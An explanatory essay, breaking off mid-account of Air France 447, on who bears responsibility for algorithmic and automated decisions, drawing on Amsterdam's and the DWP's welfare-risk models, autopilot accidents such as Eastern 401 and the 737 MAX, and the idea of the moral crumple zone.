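# Trust and Responsibility in Algorithmic Decisions: Who Is Flying the Plane?

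## What algorithmic decisions, trust and responsibility are

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person or situation that a computer system makes or informs with a score or recommendation. Banks use such decisions when they lend, and hospitals use them when they read scans. A car that automatically brakes for a pedestrian also makes one. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, describes an algorithm as a sequence of computational steps that turn input into output. Many people contribute to an algorithmic decision, and the person who chooses the data rarely signs the letter that announces the result. When the letter is wrong, it can be hard to say whose decision it was. People sometimes describe this problem by asking who is flying the plane.

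### One benefit claim, step by step

In the summer of 2023, Amsterdam was piloting a tool named Smart Check on welfare applications. The city explained in a public register of algorithms that it wanted to investigate fewer residents and still keep welfare affordable. In January 2023, while the model was still in development, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports had asked the city for the code and promptly got it. The newsroom later designed tests for the city to run on the real data. Its account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, is detailed enough to follow an application through the process.

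Well before the applicant filled in a form, the city chose what the system would predict, known as the target. The target was "investigation worthiness", meaning whether an application deserved an investigator's attention. That is a caseworker's opinion rather than a fact about the applicant, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

The city then chose to train the model on records of past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". In the ordinary process, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. A model trained on the first group and applied to the second is likely to flag too many people. The designers gave the model 15 features of applicants' behaviour and circumstances. These did not include gender or racial background, though the designers knew that some of them could stand in for either.

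The model calculated a risk score from the features, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The threshold was also a choice. Lowering it identifies more faulty applications but also sends more blameless people's applications to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set it too low for the pilot.

Amsterdam also had to decide what to do with applications that received a high score. It sent them to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city could have used the same score to refuse applications automatically, or to offer applicants help with the form, without changing the model.

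Even whether the system was fair depended on which measure the city chose. The first version flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones, which suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. But it was wrong about 40 percent of the Dutch applicants it flagged and 33 percent of the non-Dutch ones, which suggests the opposite. The city decided to equalise a third measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it considered needless investigations harmful. It reweighted the training data and retrained the model, and in testing the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost vanished. In the live pilot the bias reappeared, this time against Dutch applicants. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the city shelved the project in November 2023.

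A British benefit claim better illustrates the decision, the notice and the appeal. A new claimant of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model on these requests and has published an official record of it, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The model uses live claim data to estimate the probability of fraud. An employee reviews each high-risk request and approves or declines it.

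That employee sees no risk rating and does not know that a model sent the case. DWP also mixes in cases from a control group so that the flag does not bias the employee's judgement. This seems sensible, but it means that the employee, who can give a claimant reasons for a refusal, cannot tell her why her request was selected for review. She can appeal in the usual way or apply again, but DWP provides no separate process for contesting the model's role.

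### Rules, scores and learned models

Algorithms differ in how easily people can trace their mistakes. The simplest kind is a fixed rule, such as refusing a claim if savings exceed a set limit. A programmer wrote the rule and can point to the line of code that contains it.

A statistical score adds up weighted evidence. *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, by the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2018), gives the example of GLADYS, which estimated the chance that a patient with stomach pain had a peptic ulcer. Smoking and pain relieved by food each added 4 points, while a history of less than a year subtracted 8. One patient had 28 points of evidence for an ulcer and 12 against. The score started at minus 8 to reflect how common ulcers were, so the total, which a doctor could check on paper, was 8, corresponding to a 68 percent probability of an ulcer.

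A learned model extracts its own pattern from examples, and Johnson points out that even its programmers may not know exactly how it reaches its results. The MIT Press Reader's *Let's Stop Treating Algorithms Like They're All Created Equal* argues that people can find and correct an error in a readable algorithm, but can fix a machine-learned one only by retraining it on new data, which might introduce other biases. Amsterdam's experience supports the warning about retraining, but it also shows that a machine-learned model can be readable. The city deliberately chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of learned model whose workings people can inspect, and the model still failed.

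Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also learned models. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and the trained models can summarise a claimant's file, recommend a refusal and draft the letter. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* tool also works on text but only predicts whether a claimant's message signals a risk of harm, so that staff can answer the urgent ones first. A language model's recommendation may come without a score to compare with a threshold. It may come with fluent reasons that are not necessarily what produced it.

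### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Any of these systems can be used for decision support, where the system recommends and a person formally decides, or for full automation, where the output takes effect without anyone approving it first.

Real systems often do both. DWP maintains that its advances model involves "no automated decision making", and that is a fair description of how high-risk requests are handled. But the department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares the waiting time for those requests with the time for requests that are "approved automatically". So a claimant whom the model does not flag may get the money without an official looking at the request. Few people will complain about an automatic approval, but it is still a decision, and if the money goes to a fraudster, somebody will ask who made it.

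Engineers describe the person's position in relation to a loop. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system as it runs and can intervene, like the safety driver in a self-driving test car. When the human is out of the loop, nobody takes part in individual decisions, although people still chose the target and the threshold beforehand. Usage is looser in practice. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, for example, applies "human-in-the-loop" to any automated decision process with human input.

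You can't tell from any of these labels how much the person contributes. A reviewer is in the loop even if they have only ten seconds for each case, or if they have automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, this bias erodes a user's ability to control the system.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

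Trust is a willingness to depend on a person, an institution or a system despite the risk of being let down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* shows that philosophers disagree about what else trust involves. Most of them have had trust between people in mind. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make such dependence reasonable, whether or not anyone trusts. Reliance is how people use a system's output, whether they follow, check or override it.

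The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that public debate confuses these ideas. People tell pollsters that they have little trust in politicians or journalists, and commentators announce a wider crisis. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) observes that the same people still drink the tap water and want their operations. She thought that people who stay put when they have an alternative probably do trust, but that the conduct of people with no alternative is poor evidence either way. A claimant who needs rent money this week will submit to DWP's model whatever she thinks of it, so her reliance is no evidence of whether the model is any good.

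O'Neill's main point in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* is that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and no one else. Politicians and companies talk of rebuilding trust as if more would be better, but O'Neill says that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life" and cites the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and handed him their savings.

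O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, says that people can judge trustworthiness by evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation, and that they are usually judging a particular claim or commitment rather than someone's whole character. People outside an institution have to get this evidence indirectly, through means such as audits, and it helps them only if they can understand and assess it.

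The list only partly fits a risk score. Analysts can measure how reliable a model is, but a model can't be honest or dishonest, and any motives belong to the people who commissioned it. O'Neill advised organisations to stop trying to increase trust and to demonstrate trustworthiness instead. Spiegelhalter took up this advice and deals with the problem by asking for trustworthy claims both by the system and about it. DWP's model makes the first kind of claim whenever it marks a request as high-risk. The department made a claim of the second kind when it said the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

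Such a statement is hard to check from outside because DWP withholds the model's architecture and the description of its training data. The IMA, a UK watchdog for citizens' rights, saw classified material and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). DWP's assessment had found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while reviewers rejected the referred requests from both groups at an equivalent rate. The IMA's and DWP's findings can both be true, since other details of a claim may correlate with nationality. But a claimant cannot test either finding and has to decide whether to trust the watchdog, so O'Neill's problem remains and now applies to the watchdog.

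Trust can also be well placed in some cases and badly placed in others. In DWP's figures, flags on claimants under 35 were right more often than flags on claimants aged 35 to 44, while flags on some other age groups were right less often. Calibrated trust varies with the system's reliability in each case, so someone whose trust is calibrated would not give all these flags the same weight.

### What "responsible" can mean

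An invented case shows how many things the word "responsibility" covers. An analyst mislabels a batch of old claims. A model retrained on them then flags an honest claimant, and a caseworker declines her advance without opening the bank statement that would have cleared her. The caseworker's manager knew that false flags had surged but still cut the time for each review.

Causal responsibility belongs to whatever helped bring about the result, and the analyst's slip started it. The caseworker's role carried the duty to look at all the evidence before deciding. Most people would probably assign the most moral blame to the manager, who knew what was happening and made it worse. The department might be liable, meaning legally bound to compensate or be punished for harm, if a court found the refusal unlawful.

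Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Johnson starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes it as a relationship between an actor, who has this duty, and a forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement. In the invented case, the actor could be the department's top official and the forum a committee of Parliament.

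Something like this has happened with DWP. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP then promised to publish analysis of bias in its automated systems, according to the Public Law Project, a legal charity that had given evidence. In July 2026 the department's most senior civil servant was still writing to the committee about how well the advances model works (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

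A permanent secretary can owe that explanation without having built or even understood the model. Philosophers disagree on this point, as Lechterman (2021) explains in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*. Some hold that nobody can be accountable for a thing without being responsible for it. Others think that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. For institutions the second view looks more workable, because under the first a department could escape questions by buying a system that nobody understands. In principles that Johnson quotes, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, likewise holds that institutions should answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms produced the results.

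People may also misplace responsibility by assigning it to an operator who only partly controlled the system, whom the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In other cases, nobody may seem to be responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### Who is flying the plane?

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot returned control to the crew. One pilot put the nose down while another pulled it up. According to MIT Technology Review, the designers had meant one pilot to be in control at any time, but the aircraft did not show which one was in control or what the other was doing.

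"Who is flying the plane?" is three questions here. The first is who is controlling it at this moment, and on that night two people were, working against each other. The second is who is supposed to be controlling it, and that was one of the two. The third is who will answer for it afterwards, which the first two answers don't necessarily settle. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a study of how courts and the public responded to autopilot and cruise control, found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the human's work.

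The request for an advance divides in the same way. If the model does not flag it, a threshold that somebody set long before may control the outcome. According to DWP, a human decision-maker is supposed to be in charge of every payment. If a payment proves fraudulent or a refusal unjust, the permanent secretary explains it to Parliament. These are different people, and each is a correct answer to the cockpit question in one of its senses. The problem is worst for someone who has to explain an outcome afterwards but never controlled it.

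## How pilots and automation share control of an aircraft, and how far AI is like that

Pilots have shared control with machines for decades, and aviation has detailed rules about who is flying and who is responsible for the flight. People who build or criticise AI often borrow terms and comparisons from aviation. Microsoft sells assistants under the name Copilot, Tesla chose Autopilot for a driver-assistance system, and doctors argue about whether diagnosis could one day resemble an automatic landing. The names don't quite match what happens in a cockpit, and whether the comparisons help depends on how pilots and automation actually work there.

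### What an autopilot does

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to reach targets that a pilot has selected. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a turn to due west, a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot turns a knob to 270 and engages the heading mode. A computer uses sensor readings of the aircraft's heading, speed and altitude to calculate which way to turn and how steeply to bank, usually no more than 30 degrees. Electric actuators called servos then move the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

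The mode determines which target the autopilot follows. In heading mode, it does not follow any programmed route and holds the selected heading for as long as the fuel lasts. Altitude mode keeps the aircraft at the same barometric altitude. Vertical-speed mode holds a rate of climb or descent, and if the pilot selects a climb that the engines can't sustain, the autopilot will stall the aircraft. The autopilot has not malfunctioned in any of these cases.

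A pilot can enter a sensible number while the autopilot is in the wrong mode. In 1992 Air Inter Flight 148, an early Airbus A320, crashed near Strasbourg and killed 87 people. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the likely cause was that a pilot did not change the autopilot's mode before entering a command. Investigators thought the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, which looked almost the same on the display.

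The FAA tells pilots to check which mode is engaged, partly so that they stay aware of "who is flying the aircraft". It also warns them not to "help" a working autopilot by pushing on the controls. Some autopilots have responded by adjusting the aircraft's trim (its balance in flight) further and further against the pilot's input, and more than a few of these cases have ended in a crash.

### Pilot flying, pilot monitoring, pilot in command

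An airliner has two pilots with different jobs. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) defines the pilot flying as the one who controls the aircraft's path at a given time. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The pilot flying still has to manage the flight path when the autopilot is engaged.

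The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". The FAA preferred the new name in *AC 120-71A* (2003) because accident data and pilots' experience had shown how important the second pilot's monitoring was. The FAA counts Air France 447 among the clearest examples of what happens when monitoring fails. An FAA rule for US airlines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot monitoring* (2013), requires any pilot who is seated at the controls but not flying to monitor the flight.

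The pilot flying and the pilot monitoring can swap roles in flight, and they do it aloud. According to the aviation news report *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles* (AIN, 2015), the FAA had found that airlines' manuals did not always define the two roles clearly. It advised that the pilot flying should hand over the controls when something distracting needs their attention, with one pilot assigning the job and the other accepting it. They usually say "you have control" and "I have control", so both can give the same answer if asked who is flying.

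Command does not depend on which pilot is flying. SKYbrary's *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, part of an online aviation safety reference, explains that the captain, who commands the aircraft, decides before each leg which pilot will fly it. The captain may therefore spend the whole flight monitoring while the first officer flies. But under section 91.3 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. In an emergency, the pilot in command may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the decision in writing if the FAA asks. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also give the pilot in command full authority over the rest of the crew.

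So the law gives the same person the blame and the power to prevent it. That seems fair, provided that the power is real.

### Eastern 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami with 163 passengers and 13 crew. Its Lockheed L-1011 was four months old. When the pilots lowered the landing gear, the green light for the nose wheel did not come on, so they broke off the landing and climbed to 2,000 feet to deal with the problem. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs what happened next almost second by second.

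At 23:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying by hand, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then removed the cover of the faulty light and jammed it while trying to put it back. The captain tried to help him and sent the second officer into a bay below the cockpit to inspect the gear.

At about the time the captain gave this order, the flight recorder registered a slight downward jolt. The NTSB thought that he might have leaned on the control wheel as he turned to speak. Lockheed had designed the autopilot to yield to a push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of its two computers was engaged. Such a push switched off altitude hold without switching off the autopilot. The autopilot still stabilised the angle of the nose, but it no longer kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet. The engagement lever did not move, but one light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from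 the instrument panels.

Eastern's procedures did not allow its pilots to fly in this mode, so they had little experience with it. About two minutes after the jolt, one or both of them pulled back the throttles, probably because the speed was a little high. The aircraft began to sink with less power and slight nose-down movements of the controls.

A half-second chime sounded when the L-1011 was 250 feet too low, and nobody mentioned it. The aircraft also had a flashing amber light to warn of this, but according to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, Eastern's version suppressed the light below 2,500 feet. A minute later, an air traffic controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar. The equipment sometimes displayed false altitudes for a few sweeps, and no procedure required him to warn the crew. He asked them how things were coming along, and they replied that they would like to turn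 back to the airport.

At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft crashed into the Everglades, killing 94 passengers and five crew members. Two survivors later died of their injuries. (The FAA's page first gives a toll of 112, but its next paragraph contradicts that figure.) The nose wheel had been down and locked the whole time, but both bulbs in its indicator light had burned out.

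The autopilot was steering, the first officer was assigned to fly and the captain was in command, but none of them was keeping the aircraft at 2,000 feet. The NTSB found that the captain had not made sure a pilot was watching the flight, and it named the crew's failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause. That's hard to dispute, since the altimeters were working. But the board also reported that the autopilot could change modes with very little notice, and that pilots had come to depend on it more than its designers expected. Airlines responded to the crash by training crews to divide up their work and speak up, which is known as crew resource management.

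### The Boeing 737 MAX

Eastern's pilots knew that altitude hold existed, but the pilots of the first Boeing 737 MAX to crash had been given no way to learn about the software that was moving the tail.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down. It operated only with the autopilot off, while a pilot was flying by hand. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. It could activate again seconds after a pilot had corrected it. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual.

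On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor gave a false reading as Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept bringing it back up for most of the flight. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

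A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They didn't know about MCAS either, but they cut the power to the motor that moves the tailplane and landed safely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the symptom and respond within seconds, and a defender of the company could say that the second crew should have done what the first did. But that was a poor assumption to make about a system that relied on a single sensor, and the next accident made it look worse.

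By March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA had reminded them how to cut electric power to the tailplane. According to Ethiopia's investigators, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut that power but could not turn the tailplane back by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The NTSB later objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's handling of the aircraft, including the high thrust they had left on.

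Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and Boeing dismissed its chief executive. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal that deferred prosecution. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal charge against Boeing at the government's request.

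Lion Air's captain had a captain's authority, but it was of limited use against a function that he had never heard of.

### The machine that landed

Airliners have landed automatically in thick fog for decades. Their automatic landing systems have two or three copies of crucial equipment and need airports with suitable guidance, and the pilots remain in charge. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, lands smaller aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. It chooses an airport, alerts controllers in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically.

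On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically. The pilots put on their oxygen masks and stayed conscious, but left the system on. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) lists their reasons as poor visibility, mountainous terrain and ice. The aircraft landed itself safely near Denver.

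Meanwhile, the synthetic voice on the radio was reporting "pilot incapacitation". Sweeney and Ali (2025) first repeated this in their ABC News article, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, based on the audio, and then had to correct it.

Autoland's safety case depended on the pilot being incapacitated. According to The Air Current, Garmin argued that if nobody on board can fly, the likely alternative is a crash, so even an imperfect system is a great improvement. Regulators broadly agreed and held Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's system. The argument is much weaker with two conscious pilots on board, because the alternative might be an ordinary landing. The approved manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The operator justified the crew's choice by citing the emergency power in section 91.3.

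The pilots also had less information than a supervisor would want. The manual did not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. One pilot said on the radio that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. Garmin had designed the system for frightened passengers, whom it wanted to keep away from the controls, and had thought less about what a conscious pilot would need. The Air Current judges that if the landing had gone wrong, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for using Autoland, whether or not they'd had the information to supervise it.

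Garmin Autoland succeeded in its only recorded real-world activation as of October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). That is encouraging, but we can infer very little about the failure rate from one attempt.

### Which of aviation's safeguards AI has

The safety of automated flight depends on much besides the automation. For example, a regulator approves what an aircraft and its systems may do. Diagnostic software is the closest AI equivalent, since the US Food and Drug Administration authorises many such products for a stated use, such as flagging suspected strokes on brain scans. A US lender can generally start using a new credit model without certification, although anti-discrimination law applies to its lending decisions. A general-purpose chatbot has almost no operating limits, and people ask the same program for recipes and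 for advice about chest pain. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that certification has limits, however, because a regulator can only assess what the manufacturer discloses.

The quick feedback that pilots get is harder to reproduce with AI. An altimeter shows an unintended descent at once, so a pilot who looks at it can correct the error. A lender may wait years to discover that a borrower has defaulted, and it never discovers that an applicant it refused would have repaid. A tumour that both the software and the radiologist missed may later be found at a different hospital. Faulty code written by a chatbot may crash immediately, but a legal precedent it invents can go unnoticed until somebody looks it up.

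Pilots also hold licences, and they can die in the crashes they cause. Doctors can lose their licences too, but a misdiagnosis doesn't put them in physical danger, and a loan officer risks at most a job. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own medication bears the risk of a wrong answer herself, but she hasn't been trained to judge it, much like a passenger who presses the Autoland button. Aviation may itself stop requiring pilots to share their passengers' physical risk. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, told The Air Current that it eventually intends to move the pilot to the ground, where they would remain legally responsible.

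Flight recorders are the easiest part to copy. Investigators recovered 62 kinds of measurement from Eastern 401's recorder, and the tape of the pilots' voices survived intact. Hospitals already keep scans, US rules require lenders to keep applications for about two years, and a chatbot company can log every word of a conversation. But the person harmed by an error may still be unable to see these records. Investigators could infer from Eastern's recorder that altitude hold had disengaged, but a log of a learned model's inputs and outputs may not show why the model produced a particular output.

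After a crash, an independent body has to read the recordings. The NTSB let Eastern, Lockheed and the pilots' union take part in its investigation, but it wrote the findings itself and published them within six months. It also sent the FAA recommendations on matters unrelated to the crew, such as where to put a light switch. AI has no comparable institution that routinely investigates failures. Regulators and courts do pursue lenders, but usually to establish whether they broke the law rather than why a model went wrong. Amsterdam let journalists test its welfare model, but it did so voluntarily.

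Even a well-funded investigator would have trouble finding algorithmic errors, because they are less obvious than airliner crashes. When a loan is wrongly refused, the applicant may assume the decision was correct, and the lender has no reason to check.

### Co-pilot or autopilot?

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) makes the best case for the co-pilot comparison. Sellen and Horvitz both worked at Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in the name, but their argument doesn't depend on that. A co-pilot works under the pilot's direction, can converse naturally, has skills that complement the pilot's and can take over tasks when needed. Most importantly, the human, as pilot, makes the critical decisions and has ultimate responsibility. Sellen and Horvitz want designers to build AI systems around that hierarchy.

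They also draw warnings from the comparison. Aviation has shown that people are bad at watching a machine for rare failures, struggle to take over suddenly, lose skills they don't practise and defer to automation too readily. An AI company that takes the metaphor seriously therefore has to do more than put a human in charge.

A real co-pilot is less subservient than this account suggests. The first officer often flies the aircraft, as on Eastern 401, and when the captain is flying, the first officer must notice the captain's mistakes and intervene. Sellen and Horvitz cite the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which junior crew members were reluctant to challenge a captain. An assistant that goes along with whatever its user proposes would make a bad co-pilot. Sellen and Horvitz also suggest that AI should sometimes monitor people, as a spelling checker does, which is closer to what aviation learned.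 After Eastern 401, the NTSB urged the FAA to speed up rules on devices that warn a crew when the ground is near.

Sellen and Horvitz's view of responsibility also has some tension in it. They concede that a machine may be more accurate than a person at predictive and diagnostic tasks, and that human oversight does not always improve the outcome. They still want oversight, partly because it makes clear whom to hold accountable. But a person can be clearly accountable and have no realistic chance of catching the error. They recognize this danger, noting that people often bear the blame for badly designed systems, but a clear hierarchy alone won't remove it.

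In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, Lazarus (2026), who teaches psychiatry, resists the autopilot comparison. A doctor whose flight had landed automatically in near-zero visibility had wondered when medicine would handle its trickiest diagnoses the same way. Lazarus replies that an automatic landing has a fixed runway and predictable physics, whereas in a difficult medical case, doctor and patient may not even agree on the goal. A correct diagnosis can still fail the patient if it comes too late or if she doesn't trust it.

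This is a good objection, and it also applies outside medicine. Everyone on an aircraft wants to reach the same runway, but a lender and a loan applicant want different things. Amsterdam had to decide what its model should predict before anyone could check whether the predictions were accurate. The objection is weaker for narrow tasks, such as checking a scan for one kind of bleed, where the target is about as definite as a runway.

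Lazarus is less convincing about aviation. He says it is still clear who is responsible when a plane lands itself, but the King Air's landing raised that very question, and lawyers argued for years over responsibility for the MAX crashes. He also calls autopilot "abdication", but the FAA's handbook makes the pilot a manager who must constantly check the automation, so a pilot who abdicates is misusing it. He prefers a comparison with a pilot who knows when to trust the instruments and when to question them, which autopilots already require.

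The British model for benefit advances picks out people for a closer look, so it is probably most like airport security screening. Neither earlier comparison fits it very well, because it doesn't take control as an autopilot does, and it doesn't advise the official who reviews the request.

Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics asked The Air Current what information and abilities a person must have before anyone can hold them accountable for an aircraft. That question does carry over to AI. Eastern's captain had a working altimeter and controls, but Lion Air's captain had no description of the software he was fighting. The official who turns down an advance has the claimant's file and the power to decide. That may be enough for her to answer for the refusal, but she cannot answer for the selection, because she doesn't know that a model made it.

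## How blame for automated accidents falls on the operator

American courts have been deciding who is responsible for an autopilot's mistakes since the 1950s. Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang traced this history in their Data & Society study of autopilot and cruise control. Newspapers had described early autopilots as replacements for the pilot. In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic on a flight programmed on punched cards, and *Time* reported that the crew had little to do and played cards. Blame for crashes mostly stayed with pilots and airlines rather than shifting to the makers of the machines, even though the machines did so much of the flying.

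### Autopilots in court

In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a faulty autopilot put an airliner into a sudden, extreme manoeuvre that injured a passenger. One of the autopilot's parts had been replaced the day before because of trouble with altitude hold. The passenger sued the airline and lost because the jury thought it had taken due care. A California appeal court reversed the verdict, saying the airline had to prove that the accident had an unknown and unpreventable cause. Elish and Hwang call this strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, though the airline could still have avoided liability by proving such a cause.

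Courts could also blame pilots for leaving the autopilot off. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed while landing in the turbulent wake of a jet. The plaintiff blamed air traffic controllers for bad instructions, but the court blamed the pilot because he had not engaged the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence.

Manufacturers did better. *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) followed the unexplained crash of a passenger aircraft into a mountain. The plaintiff argued that the crew had unknowingly switched off the autopilot with an unguarded switch. But Bendix, which made the autopilot, had warned in its manual that this could happen, and the court decided that the warning amounted to a guard. That seems generous to Bendix, since a crew that doesn't know it has touched a switch has no reason to check the manual.

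Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot makers. But in *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, a federal appeal court upheld a jury's verdict against a manufacturer. Although crashes usually destroy evidence of an autopilot malfunction, the plaintiff in this case had evidence that the autopilot was engaged and had malfunctioned when it should have disengaged.

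These are only a handful of cases, and Elish and Hwang admit that the early ones are mixed. They also group pilots with airlines, although an airline that pays damages is in a very different position from a pilot who loses their reputation. But the pattern fits the regulations, which make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft.

Aviation's technical standards also tend to put the blame on the pilot. Under guidance the FAA issued in 2011 for small aircraft, not airliners, designers had to allow three seconds between a pilot recognising an autopilot malfunction and starting to correct it, or one second while the aircraft was manoeuvring or approaching to land. Elish and Hwang knew of no research behind either number. In 2017 the FAA replaced its detailed small-aircraft rules with broader performance standards, so the figures show how regulators reasoned, not what the rules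 now require.

Allowing for slow human reactions is sensible, but Elish (2019) noticed in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it can leave the pilot with the blame. An autopilot that gives the pilot the specified time to react has worked correctly by the terms of its certificate. If the handover then confuses the pilot and the aircraft crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

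The NTSB attributed most accidents involving US airlines between 1978 and 1990, a period when cockpits were becoming more automated, to crew error. This seems to fit the pattern of blaming operators, and Elish and Hwang reasonably treat "pilot error" as a catch-all that hides other causes. But flying also became safer in those years. If better machinery prevented many mechanical accidents, human mistakes would make up a larger share of the rest even if investigators assigned blame fairly.

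### What a moral crumple zone is

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident despite having had only limited control, and this protects the reputation of the technology. She says this can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as it should have but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Two months later, the Associated Press ran its article on the official report under the headline "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident".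 Readers learned only at the end of the article that the plant's design made it especially hard to control.

Elish says that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse. But she objects that the story left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Because the operators were partly to blame, the concept is harder to apply than it sounds. Saying that an operator got too much blame requires some idea of the right amount, and Elish offers no way to measure it.

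She uses a counterexample to explain when to expect a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25 was a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating it hadn't, so the technician would give the dose again. Yet hardly anyone blamed the technicians. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* attributed the accident to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline.

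Timing was part of the reason. Elish thinks that moral crumple zones tend to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, and by then months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong apart from patients' reports of pain, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island knew they had an emergency but lacked the information or authority to deal with it. Finally, the Therac-25 did not work as its designers intended. Elish argues that the system at Three Mile Island did, and that the fault lay in the design, which is much harder to explain in a headline.

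### Air France 447

Elish's other main example is the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots worked against each other at the controls. In July 2012, the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published a final report that reconstructed the flight second by second.

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Shortly after 2 a.m. GMT, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge at 35,000 feet. The younger co-pilot, aged 32, was at the controls. The captain had implicitly made him his deputy, although the other co-pilot had more than twice as many flying hours.

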